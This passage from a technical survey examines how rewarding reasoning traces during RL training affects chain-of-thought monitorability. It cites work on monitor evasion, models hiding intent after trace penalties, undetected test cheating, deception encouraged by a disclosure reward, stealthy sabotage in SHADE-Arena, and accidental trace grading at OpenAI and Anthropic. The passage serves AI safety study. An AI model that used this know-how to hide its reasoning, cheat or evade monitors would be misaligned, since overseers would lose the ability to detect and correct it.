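| R²-Write with α at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| CEDAR-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.33 |

R²-Write defines success as beating the reference text. TRACE has no gate, but it gives correctness a weight of 2, which is just enough to rank every correct answer above every wrong one. CEDAR-GRPO can give a wrong answer with an exemplary trace twice the reward of a correct answer with a poor trace. It still improved accuracy on every task, so ranking correct answers first isn't essential if the rewarded features really help the model find the answer. None of these experiments compares the same reward with and without a gate.

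A gate also removes the bonus from all-wrong groups, where trace rewards can add the most. It doesn't help in all-correct groups, because every rollout passes it. rStar2-Agent avoids part of that problem by selecting among correct rollouts, which leaves their rewards equal.

Capping the length bonus works under GRPO only if the bonus stops rising completely. The arctan term in the TRACE experiment levels off but keeps rising. Four correct traces of 40, 50, 60 and 70 sentences would get length rewards between 0.921 and 0.955. If their TRACE scores are equal, GRPO turns these small differences into advantages of −1.49, −0.25, +0.58 and +1.17, so training still favours the longest trace. A bonus that stopped rising at 30 sentences would give all four the same length reward and leave no incentive to write more than 30.

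A diagnostic kept out of training can expose gaming, though it doesn't prevent it. For the length reward, the count of "alternatively," served as this diagnostic. The word became rarer as the traces grew, which suggests that the added length didn't reflect deeper exploration. A useful diagnostic has to measure something the reward doesn't, and preferably uses a different judge. It also has to be kept out of the developer's other decisions. If a team uses the held-out score to choose its reward weights or final model, that score becomes a target too, though under much weaker optimization pressure than in training.

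## Which trace rewards make reasoning harder to monitor

A trace reward can do harm without changing accuracy if it reduces monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell from the trace what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) argues that nobody can realistically check 10,000 lines of code written by a very capable model, but reasoning models often write down what they intend to do. A second language model can read that text and flag problems such as subverted tests. In OpenAI's coding environments, a monitor given both traces and actions caught far more misbehaviour than one given only actions.

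Rewarding a model based on the text of its reasoning trace could make the trace harder to monitor, because a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. OpenAI found that models penalised for writing about misbehaviour wrote about it less but continued some of the misbehaviour. It recommends that developers of frontier models avoid strong optimisation pressure on traces. Light pressure improved performance in its experiments, but OpenAI advises extreme caution even with light pressure, because developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. A grader given the trace along with the answer can apply the same pressure by accident.

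Taken literally, the recommendation covers most of the trace rewards discussed so far, from length bonuses to repair scores, but some are probably riskier than others.

### Text and computation

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, offer a way to predict which rewards will reduce monitorability before any training takes place. They split the total reward into two parts:

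R = R_output + R_trace

The trace reward depends only on the text of the trace, so it affects which words the model writes there. The output reward depends only on the final output and affects the computation, meaning the work the model has to do in the trace to get that output right. Kaufmann and colleagues ask whether the words that earn a high trace reward can still describe the computation that earns a high output reward.

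If no such words exist, the two rewards are in conflict, and the framework predicts that monitorability will fall. If some text can do both, the rewards are orthogonal. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, since a model can describe any plan in capitals. The rewards are aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the model do computation that also improves the output. One example is an accurate process reward for valid steps, which the framework predicts will improve monitorability.

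The paper's example of a conflict is a task in which the model tracks a series of coin flips in its trace and then reports the final state. A length penalty rewards the model for writing less, so it abbreviates, and a reader can no longer tell for certain what it is reasoning about. The same penalty would be orthogonal if its threshold were high enough for the model to write out its full reasoning without being penalized.

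Kaufmann and colleagues tested several rewards on this task and on a coding task. Monitorability dropped under the in-conflict rewards and stayed high under the others. The in-conflict rewards were also much harder to optimize, which may explain why monitorability did not drop in some earlier experiments that put pressure on traces.

The framework assumes that traces start out transparent, with all the critical steps of a difficult problem written out. It also mainly concerns computation that the model can't do without the trace. These assumptions matter most for orthogonal rewards. An orthogonal reward permits informative text but doesn't encourage it, so only the model's existing tendencies keep the trace informative.

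### Applying the framework to five signals

The classifications below are inferences from these definitions and from the experiments in earlier sections. They are not findings by Kaufmann and colleagues.

| Signal | Likely case | Where a conflict could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on expressed confusion | Doubtful | The model is still confused but loses reward for writing so |
| Bonus for repair | Aligned if the error is genuine | The model could have solved the problem without an error |
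| Reward for progress | Mostly aligned | The model already knows the answer, or has to try approaches that may fail |
| Repetition penalty | Mostly orthogonal | The work itself is repetitive |
| Truncation | Orthogonal if the limit is generous | The necessary reasoning doesn't fit, or the rule reacts to wording |

The penalty on confusion is the hardest to classify. Suppose a model can't decide between two readings of a question, and a detector penalises the sentence "I'm not sure which reading is right". The model could avoid the penalty by working out which reading is right, which would be an aligned outcome. It could also pick one reading and write about it confidently while remaining just as confused. Training may produce the second change first, because only the wording has to change.

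The outcome reward might not stop a model from learning to leave out its doubts. In Nyandwi and colleagues' same-question comparison, expressed uncertainty made almost no difference to accuracy. If that reflects cause and effect, a model could stop expressing doubt and still get almost as many answers right. The overseer would then lose the sentences that show where an answer is shaky.

A bonus for repairing mistakes is compatible with an accurate trace when the mistake is real, because the outcome reward also favours the fix. But if the model plants an error in order to repair it, a deliberate error looks like a real mistake in the trace. An overseer who judged the model's reliability by counting its mistakes would be misled.

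Progress rewards are harder to earn with words alone, because the trace has to make the correct answer more probable. But an accurate trace can still earn less reward. Progressive confidence shaping favours delaying the answer on easy problems, and RePro's stability score favours leaving out failed approaches on hard ones.

A model can avoid a penalty on exact repetition and still give an accurate account of its reasoning, because it rarely has to write the same 40 tokens twice. The main exception is legitimate checking, such as rerunning code with new inputs.

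Truncation determines which rollouts can earn the full reward, even though it doesn't score the text. A fixed limit pushes the model toward shorter reasoning. If a detector cuts off rollouts for doubtful wording, and those rollouts count as failures, truncation penalizes the model for expressing confusion. T3's count of remaining candidates is safer in this respect because it doesn't depend on wording.

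### Length limits on reasoning models

The coin-flip task is deliberately simple, and earlier evidence on length penalties was mixed. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure. ThinkPrune cuts each rollout at a fixed limit and scores what remains, so it directly tests simple truncation. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises deviations from it. GLP rewards correct rollouts for being shorter than others in their group.

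The monitorability test added an influence to the model's input, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong diagnosis. A monitor then read only the trace and judged whether the influence had affected the answer. The score combines how often the monitor detects a real influence with how often it avoids false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

Monitorability fell only slightly in most cases. When the influence was a user's opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting point, even with traces up to 70% shorter. On the medical questions, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with its smallest budget, 512 tokens, which lowered all three models' scores by more than 0.2, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

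The framework explains part of this, since a model can acknowledge an influence in one sentence and moderate pressure leaves room for it. But the loss of monitorability tracked how much training had shortened the traces relative to the original model's, whereas under this explanation their absolute length should matter most. Olmo3-7B with the smallest budget wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. So the strength of the pressure seems to matter, as well as the space left in the trace.

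Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, which they define as how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions:

NSG = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer predicts 80% of answers without the trace and 86% with it, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered the same question less consistently, which no trace could make up for. ThinkPrune shortened traces by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B without reducing NSG. This is encouraging for moderate truncation, although a fixed limit, unlike a confusion detector, doesn't depend on what the trace contains.

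A tighter limit on response length may even make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different maximum response lengths. Average monitorability was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with 8,192, although the model performed slightly better on the task with the longer limit. They suggest that long responses during training encourage diffuse reasoning that is harder to follow.

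### Nonsense in the trace

A trace can also become hard to read when no reward targets its content. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the fall 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, varied three training settings on small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

The first was temperature, which controls how often the model samples unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for randomness, several models began to scatter unrelated words and fragments of code through their traces, while their accuracy on grade-school mathematics held steady or rose. This rarely or never happened at 1.3 or without the bonus, though with a larger set of problems it happened at 1.5 even without the bonus. The steps needed for the answer usually remained readable.

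The second was the KL term, GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the reference copy. The researchers also tried rewarding drift, and the models often solved the problem legibly and then added long strings of meaningless symbols. In the framework's terms, this reward was orthogonal, and the models earned it after finishing the useful reasoning. At a temperature of 0.3, traces often stayed normal throughout.

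The third was a token budget. The researchers hoped to produce compressed reasoning that worked but was unreadable to people, and they found no good example. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the model mostly stopped doing useful work and adjusted its text to hit exactly 50 tokens. When they lowered the budget gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The coin-flip result may therefore depend on the task's steps being easy to abbreviate.

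These findings come from small models, and the researchers didn't test whether removing the nonsense would change the answers. They cite an earlier experiment in which cutting the illegible parts out of DeepSeek-R1's traces lowered its accuracy considerably. A reader also reported strange language in Qwen3-4B after penalising traces outside a window of 800 to 1,200 tokens, though the logs no longer exist. Qwen3-4B's traces had been getting shorter, and the penalty pushed it to write more.

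### Outcome rewards don't guarantee informative traces

Rewarding only the answer, instead of the trace, may also be risky. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) tested this on 40 reasoning tasks with two measurements. Causal importance compares the model's probability for its final answer after each part of the trace with the probability after the whole trace. A value near 0 means that the answer was effectively fixed before the model started writing. Sufficiency is the share of traces for which a second model gives the same answer with or without the question.

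With Qwen2.5-3B, outcome-only training lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Yu and colleagues then trained models to answer directly, without a reasoning trace. On tasks where both measurements had ended up low, these models scored about 5 points higher than the ones that reasoned. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned scored about 18 points higher.

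These runs had no trace reward, so nothing could conflict with the output reward. The framework can accommodate the result because the model could solve many of these tasks without the trace. But the result also shows that ordinary training can remove the trace's content when the model doesn't need the trace.

Xiong and colleagues found that training data strongly affects monitorability. They trained two models on different subjects and measured monitorability with misleading hints and similar tests. The table shows the best gain over the starting model in the first 300 steps, then the further change up to step 800.

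| Training data | First 300 steps | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably overstated, since each comes from the best checkpoint in that period. Monitorability didn't reliably improve with task performance. Problems that the model usually failed were also worse for training than easy ones, with an average score of 0.21 compared with 0.39.

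Xiong and colleagues also report that the score rose along with the model's attention to the question, while attention from the answer back to the reasoning tended to fall. A model could therefore mention a hint in its trace without using the trace to reach its answer.

### Rewarding informative traces

Some researchers conclude that developers should train for monitorability directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from what a monitor needs. Let I be the information that the trace gives about some property of the output, such as whether code is safe, beyond what the prompt already reveals. They prove that, for an ideal monitor, reading the trace raises accuracy by at most

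√(2 · I)

If I is 0.02, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points. A trace that carries no information about the output can't help, and even an informative one may not, for example if it shows which algorithm the code will use but nothing about whether the code is safe.

Their reward asks how well each trace predicts its own output compared with the other traces in the GRPO group:

r = log P(output | own trace) − log(average of P(output | trace) over the group)

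Anwar and colleagues divide this by the output's length. Suppose a group has four traces, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so r is log(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.07, before the division. If all four traces make the output equally likely, r is 0. The reward needs no labels and no monitor, so training doesn't expose the model to a particular monitor that it could learn to evade. A model could in principle raise r by copying its output into the trace, but they didn't observe this.

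In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use the reward in a separate training stage. They concentrate it on the least informative traces and limit how much the model can change the output that follows a given trace, which discourages it from giving ordinary words a private meaning. They first compressed the traces of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty, then tried to restore monitorability. A judge scored monitorability from 0 to 4 by combining legibility (whether a person can follow the trace) with coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning behind the output).

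| Benchmark | Before compression | After compression | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

According to the abstract, the method recovers most or all of the monitorability lost to compression. These results support "most" only on GPQA-Diamond. The compression also caused little loss of monitorability.

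A harder test used a 7-billion-parameter model that earlier training had taught to cheat on programming tests without revealing it in the trace. After the repair stage, a monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, and falsely flagged 3.9% of honest solutions. The model also cheated less, in 26.6% of solutions, down from 86.3%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of all solutions to about 17%, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

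Yu and colleagues used a simpler method, adding either causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward. Rewarding one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise sufficiency by repeating the question in its trace, but the gains remained when they removed paraphrases of the question and measured again. This check doesn't cover a way to inflate causal importance. Causal importance is highest when the answer becomes likely only near the end of the trace, so a model could raise it by padding the beginning, as with progressive confidence shaping.

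### Paying for disclosure

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a model for writing down what influenced it. They add an influence to the training prompts, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive. They then judge separately whether the answer matches the outcome the influence was meant to produce and whether the trace attributes the decision to that influence.

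| | Trace attributes the decision to the influence | Trace doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the target | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't match | −2 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning with this reward raised average monitorability scores for all three models under all three monitors. The gains ranged from less than one point to 30.5 points on a 100-point scale. Fu and colleagues also calculated a more conservative score, because an answer might have matched the target without the influence. That score also rose in every case.

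The reward also creates an incentive to deceive. A model that stays honest when given a reason to deceive earns 0, while one that deceives and explains why earns 4. In a group of four rollouts with two of each, GRPO gives the deceptive rollouts an advantage of +1 and the honest ones −1. Training could therefore make deception more common as well as easier to detect. In one example, the model has to market an app that secretly collects user data. After training, the model writes in its trace that the instruction overrides the ethical implications of the deception. Giving honest refusals the same reward as disclosed deception would remove this incentive.

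Studies of disclosure and informativeness rewards don't show what happens when a model tries to avoid detection. Fu and colleagues didn't test their models under instructions to conceal their reasoning. After training GPT-OSS-120B, Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in its ability to control its trace on request once they accounted for length. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) introduced the legibility and coverage scores in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, and describe them as a complement to adversarial tests, not a replacement.

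OpenAI's recommendation allows for methods like these, since it applies only until researchers find ways to optimize traces without teaching models to hide their intent. But rewards for informative traces differ from the confusion and recovery signals because they encourage text that reveals what the model will do, including any doubts that affect the output. Penalizing confusion encourages the model to leave doubts out of the trace, whether or not it has resolved them.

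## What developers do with traces during training

Developers can also monitor a training run with trace diagnostics that don't affect the reward. This monitoring can expose mistakes in the reward.

### Answer thrashing

Anthropic found one such mistake while reviewing training data. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switches between two answers, often working out one and then writing the other. In the published example, the model repeatedly calculates the area of a triangle as 24 square centimetres but writes 48 as the answer. It identifies the error, objects in capital letters, writes that a demon has possessed it, and submits 48.

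A detector of confusion cycles would probably flag this trace, even though the model correctly calculated the area as 24. The training label was wrong, and training had given a higher reward for 48. Anthropic's explanation is that the model had memorised the rewarded answer, which then conflicted with its own calculation. An attribution graph, which maps the internal features that contribute to an output, supported this by tracing "48" to a feature already active during the problem statement. That analysis covers a single transcript, and Anthropic says only that thrashing often happened on mislabelled problems.

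Anthropic reports "a number of cases" of thrashing but gives no rate. It estimates that an internal feature associated with panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. But the feature was also active in many long traces with no expressed distress, so this isn't an estimate of how often thrashing occurred. Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use.

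Penalizing confusion would have hidden the bad label. Suppose all four rollouts in a GRPO group answer 48, but one thrashes first. With the outcome reward alone, every advantage is 0, so training doesn't discourage the thrashing. If a detector subtracts 0.1 for thrashing, that rollout gets an advantage of −1.73, and the three that confidently give the wrong answer get +0.58. The model would learn to answer 48 without showing confusion. If developers don't penalize thrashing, they can search for similar traces and check the labels on those problems.

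### Runaway loops in Nvidia's agents

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes runaway loops, a failure closer to an ordinary confusion cycle. An agent investigates exhaustively and finds nothing, then reopens the conclusion it has already reached and repeats the investigation. Nvidia's researchers identified these loops by reading the reasoning after benchmark runs, not training rollouts. The figures below come from a test in which an agent handles banking requests.

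| Banking test, 776 rollouts | Before the distillation stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway loops | 153 (19.7%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Rollouts that hit an output limit | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| Average output per rollout | 35,173 tokens | 13,669 tokens |

Nvidia suggests watching the truncation rate and the output per rollout together as an early warning. The length of each model call is less useful, because a looping agent at first makes more calls of ordinary length, and its last stretch of reasoning becomes extremely long only later.

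On the banking test, the warning signs track the loops closely. About 162 rollouts hit a limit and 153 looped, although Nvidia doesn't say how many did both. It gives no loop counts for the other benchmarks, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual reasoning, truncation fell from 39.0% to 1.9%, but some of the truncated rollouts may only have needed a higher limit. The signal is more useful for deciding when to investigate a run than for scoring individual rollouts.

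Nvidia removed almost all the loops without training on a loop detector. In the distillation stage, the model writes a response and a specialised teacher model rates each token. The token's advantage is

A = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher assigns a token a probability of 0.2 and the student assigns it 0.1, the advantage is +0.69. Training therefore reinforces a token that ends the reasoning whenever the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does.

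Nvidia's measurements suggest that the model became more likely to stop reasoning after distillation. On ten rollouts that had looped, the median peak probability of ending the reasoning rose from 0.043 before distillation to 0.729 afterwards, when the model closed its reasoning in six of the ten. The comparison uses different stretches of text before and after, so it doesn't isolate the cause. Some of the teachers had also been trained with length rewards, which may have contributed indirectly.

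The way a system runs a model can change how often the model loops, even when its training stays the same. Before distillation, storing the weights of the model's expert layers in a 4-bit format raised the share of looping rollouts in the banking test from 19.7% to 28.2%. With an 8-bit format, the share was 17.9%. A developer who sees loops increase should check how the system runs the model before blaming the reward.

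### Traces that OpenAI graded by accident

OpenAI advised against strong optimisation pressure on traces in 2025, and in 2026 it disclosed that it had graded some by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of the disclosure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains what happened and assesses OpenAI's evidence. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.)

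During reinforcement learning for some recent OpenAI models, graders (language models that score transcripts for the reward) could read the reasoning trace. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader that could read the trace scored 1.5% of rollouts. The problem also affected GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI discovered it after building a system to detect trace grading automatically and then scanning earlier training runs.

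OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. It found that graders that could see the trace agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders without the trace agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. The models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

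OpenAI also tested how much pressure it takes to change a trace. Several properties of the traces, including how confident they sounded, did not change under various amounts of reinforcement learning. All but one of the experiments applied trace pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

Redwood Research broadly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. It estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern about deployment that the accident would otherwise have raised. Its remaining doubts are mainly about effects too small for the tests to detect. For example, two trace-blind graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time. A comparison against that baseline could miss a grader that changed its verdict in 1% of cases because of something in the trace.

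Redwood gives a hypothetical example in which the model mentions a misaligned goal, such as seeking power, in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stays the same, and the monitorability score wouldn't change. The penalty would apply to 0.1% of 1.5% of rollouts, or about one in 67,000. Redwood's review gives this product as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

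Redwood estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the grading suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similarly concerning statements. Even if it did, Redwood thinks the trace would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The larger loss would be evidence about the model's goals, which a developer would want before giving the model more opportunities to act on them.

Readers' trust in OpenAI also affects how convincing they find its evidence. The company answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information to its post, but it keeps the scale of its training secret. Redwood says the post would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

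### Traces exposed at Anthropic

In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed a much smaller error. The reward signal had depended on the trace in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly late in training. All of these episodes involved simulated users asking for long reports on topics related to misuse.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a larger error that Anthropic disclosed later, in which about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the trace to the reward function. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the figure in the Opus 4.6 system card covered only a small part of that model's exposure. Anthropic traced the error to three kinds of training task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and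 mathematics tasks.

Exposure matters only if the trace changes the reward. One reader of Redwood's criticism argued that it probably didn't, because the reward for an office task should depend on whether the model completed the task. Another replied that a reward model may also apply general rules of conduct, and could lower the score when the model writes in its trace that it intends to cheat. The 8% figure includes every episode in which the trace could have affected the reward, whether or not it did, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

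Redwood's main criticism is that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the earlier error. It argues that such mistakes could be disastrous with more powerful models. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely heavily on being able to monitor traces, so protecting them wasn't among the company's top priorities.

A simple audit would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. For an error that affects fewer than 0.01% of episodes, the same sample has less than a 1% chance. Redwood suggests a test that works at a larger scale, in which developers change the trace, leave the rest of the rollout alone and check whether the reward changes. It speculates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

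Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 hides information in the wording of its traces. It trained two copies of the base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, one with the original traces and one with paraphrased versions. If the original wording had carried a hidden code, paraphrasing should have destroyed most of it and lowered performance. The two copies did about equally well on AIME 2025. This is good evidence against a hidden code in the mathematics traces, but the test can't detect thoughts the model never wrote down.

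The system card also reports results from SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test in which the model has to complete a harmful side task without looking suspicious to a monitor. When the monitor could read the traces, Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in 74% of them and Opus 4.6 in only 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the task undetected in 18% of attempts, more often than earlier models. Anthropic interprets this as a real improvement in stealthy sabotage. The exposed traces or greater general ability could have contributed, and the published comparison doesn't separate the two.

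### What the accidents imply for deliberate trace rewards

Most trace rewards would apply far more pressure than these accidents did. The share of graded rollouts is only part of the dose, since a grader can read a trace and ignore it. A rough measure, which follows from Redwood's assumption that the effect scales linearly, is

dose = share of rollouts graded × (spread in reward due to the trace / total spread in reward)

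For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader received 1.5% of rollouts. If the trace accounted for 1% of the spread in reward, which Redwood treats as small enough for OpenAI's tests to miss, the dose would be 0.00015. RSP, the method that scores repairs, uses the trace reward only when all eight rollouts are wrong. On a problem that the model solves one time in ten, this happens in 43% of groups. In those groups, the trace reward accounts for the entire spread, so the dose is 0.43, almost 3,000 times the figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

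The gap may be much smaller in absolute terms, because frontier training runs are so large. Redwood Research guesses that the run could have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case a dose of 0.00015 would equal 1.5 billion tokens of full trace pressure. The whole plain PPO run for the 7-billion-parameter model in the ESPO experiments generated 1.07 billion tokens. A tiny share of a frontier run could therefore apply more trace pressure than an entire academic experiment. Redwood regards this as the main reason not to dismiss small accidents.

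What the graders were looking for also matters.

| Case | Rollouts in which the reward could depend on the trace | Known target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, earlier disclosure | Under 0.01% | Long reports on misuse-related topics |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | Not the trace itself |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% | Computer use, office work, some science and mathematics |
| Penalty on expressed confusion | Up to 100% | Doubt and repetition in the trace |

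A grader that sees the trace by accident might respond to it rarely and for different reasons each time, so many of its effects could cancel out. A confusion detector would push training in the same direction whenever it found the wording it was built to penalise. Finding no clear effect from accidental grading is therefore weak evidence that a confusion penalty would be safe.

OpenAI's separate experiments are more relevant because some of them measured how confident the traces sounded, which is close to what a confusion penalty would change. They suggest that pressure on the scale of the accident is unlikely to make traces much more confident. They don't show that more pressure would be harmless, and Redwood Research warns that other properties may change faster. It recommends repeating the experiments for properties such as how often the model admits to misaligned tendencies.

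Rare statements are also hard to measure. If a model mentions a concerning goal in one trace in 1,000, a test of 1,000 traces has a 37% chance of finding no mention, even if training has changed nothing. A developer needs about 3,000 traces for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention, and many more to tell whether the rate has fallen. Expressions of doubt are much more common, so a developer could measure a decline in them with far fewer traces.

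### Current practice

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep traces out of the reward. Anthropic says it tried to avoid directly influencing the content of Opus 4.6's traces during reinforcement learning. But before that stage, it trained the model on traces from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5, so the style of the traces did not develop freely.

OpenAI now relies partly on its automatic detector to catch trace grading, and it also measures how monitorable its models' reasoning is. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduces tests for this and warns that monitorability may be fragile to changes in training methods and data. OpenAI has since released datasets and code for the tests, though some tests depend on private or restricted data. It has also added results to the system cards for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. Publishing the tests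 lets other developers report comparable figures and makes a gradual decline in monitorability easier to notice.

Training can put pressure on traces even when graders never see them. Redwood Research points out that rewards for the final output can change how a model writes its trace, and that a new model can inherit problems when it trains on text from an older one. Redwood thinks it very plausible that these effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. It guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do, largely because of this indirect pressure.

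Nvidia deliberately rewards some features of the trace. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a teacher model for video tasks that earns slightly less for long reasoning, but only when its answer is correct. A correct answer with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning gets the full reward. The reward then falls in a straight line to 95% at 4,096 tokens and stays there.

Nvidia describes this penalty as a preference of at most 5% for concise reasoning. But standard GRPO cancels out the size of such a penalty. If only one of 16 correct rollouts exceeds 1,024 tokens, it gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among 16 rollouts would get.

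Nvidia also penalises the same teacher for malformed reasoning. If a response doesn't contain exactly one properly marked reasoning section, Nvidia sets its task reward to zero and its advantage to −5. Normalisation in a group of 16 can never produce an advantage below −3.87, so this penalty is stronger than any that a wrong answer could receive through ordinary GRPO. The format rule is orthogonal in the framework of Kaufmann and colleagues, because a model can satisfy it while describing its reasoning in any words.

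Nvidia also applies a small penalty on reasoning length to the teacher model for conversation. About 4% of the main model's reinforcement learning prompts use a medium-effort mode, in which the reward also depends on length. Across one set of benchmarks, that mode uses a little under half as many tokens as the regular mode and is about 9% less accurate.

None of these rewards measures confusion or recovery. The closest is Nvidia's penalty on duplicate tool calls by a teacher model that crops, rotates and compares images. It discourages a form of repetition, but it is based on the model's actions, not on what the model writes about them.
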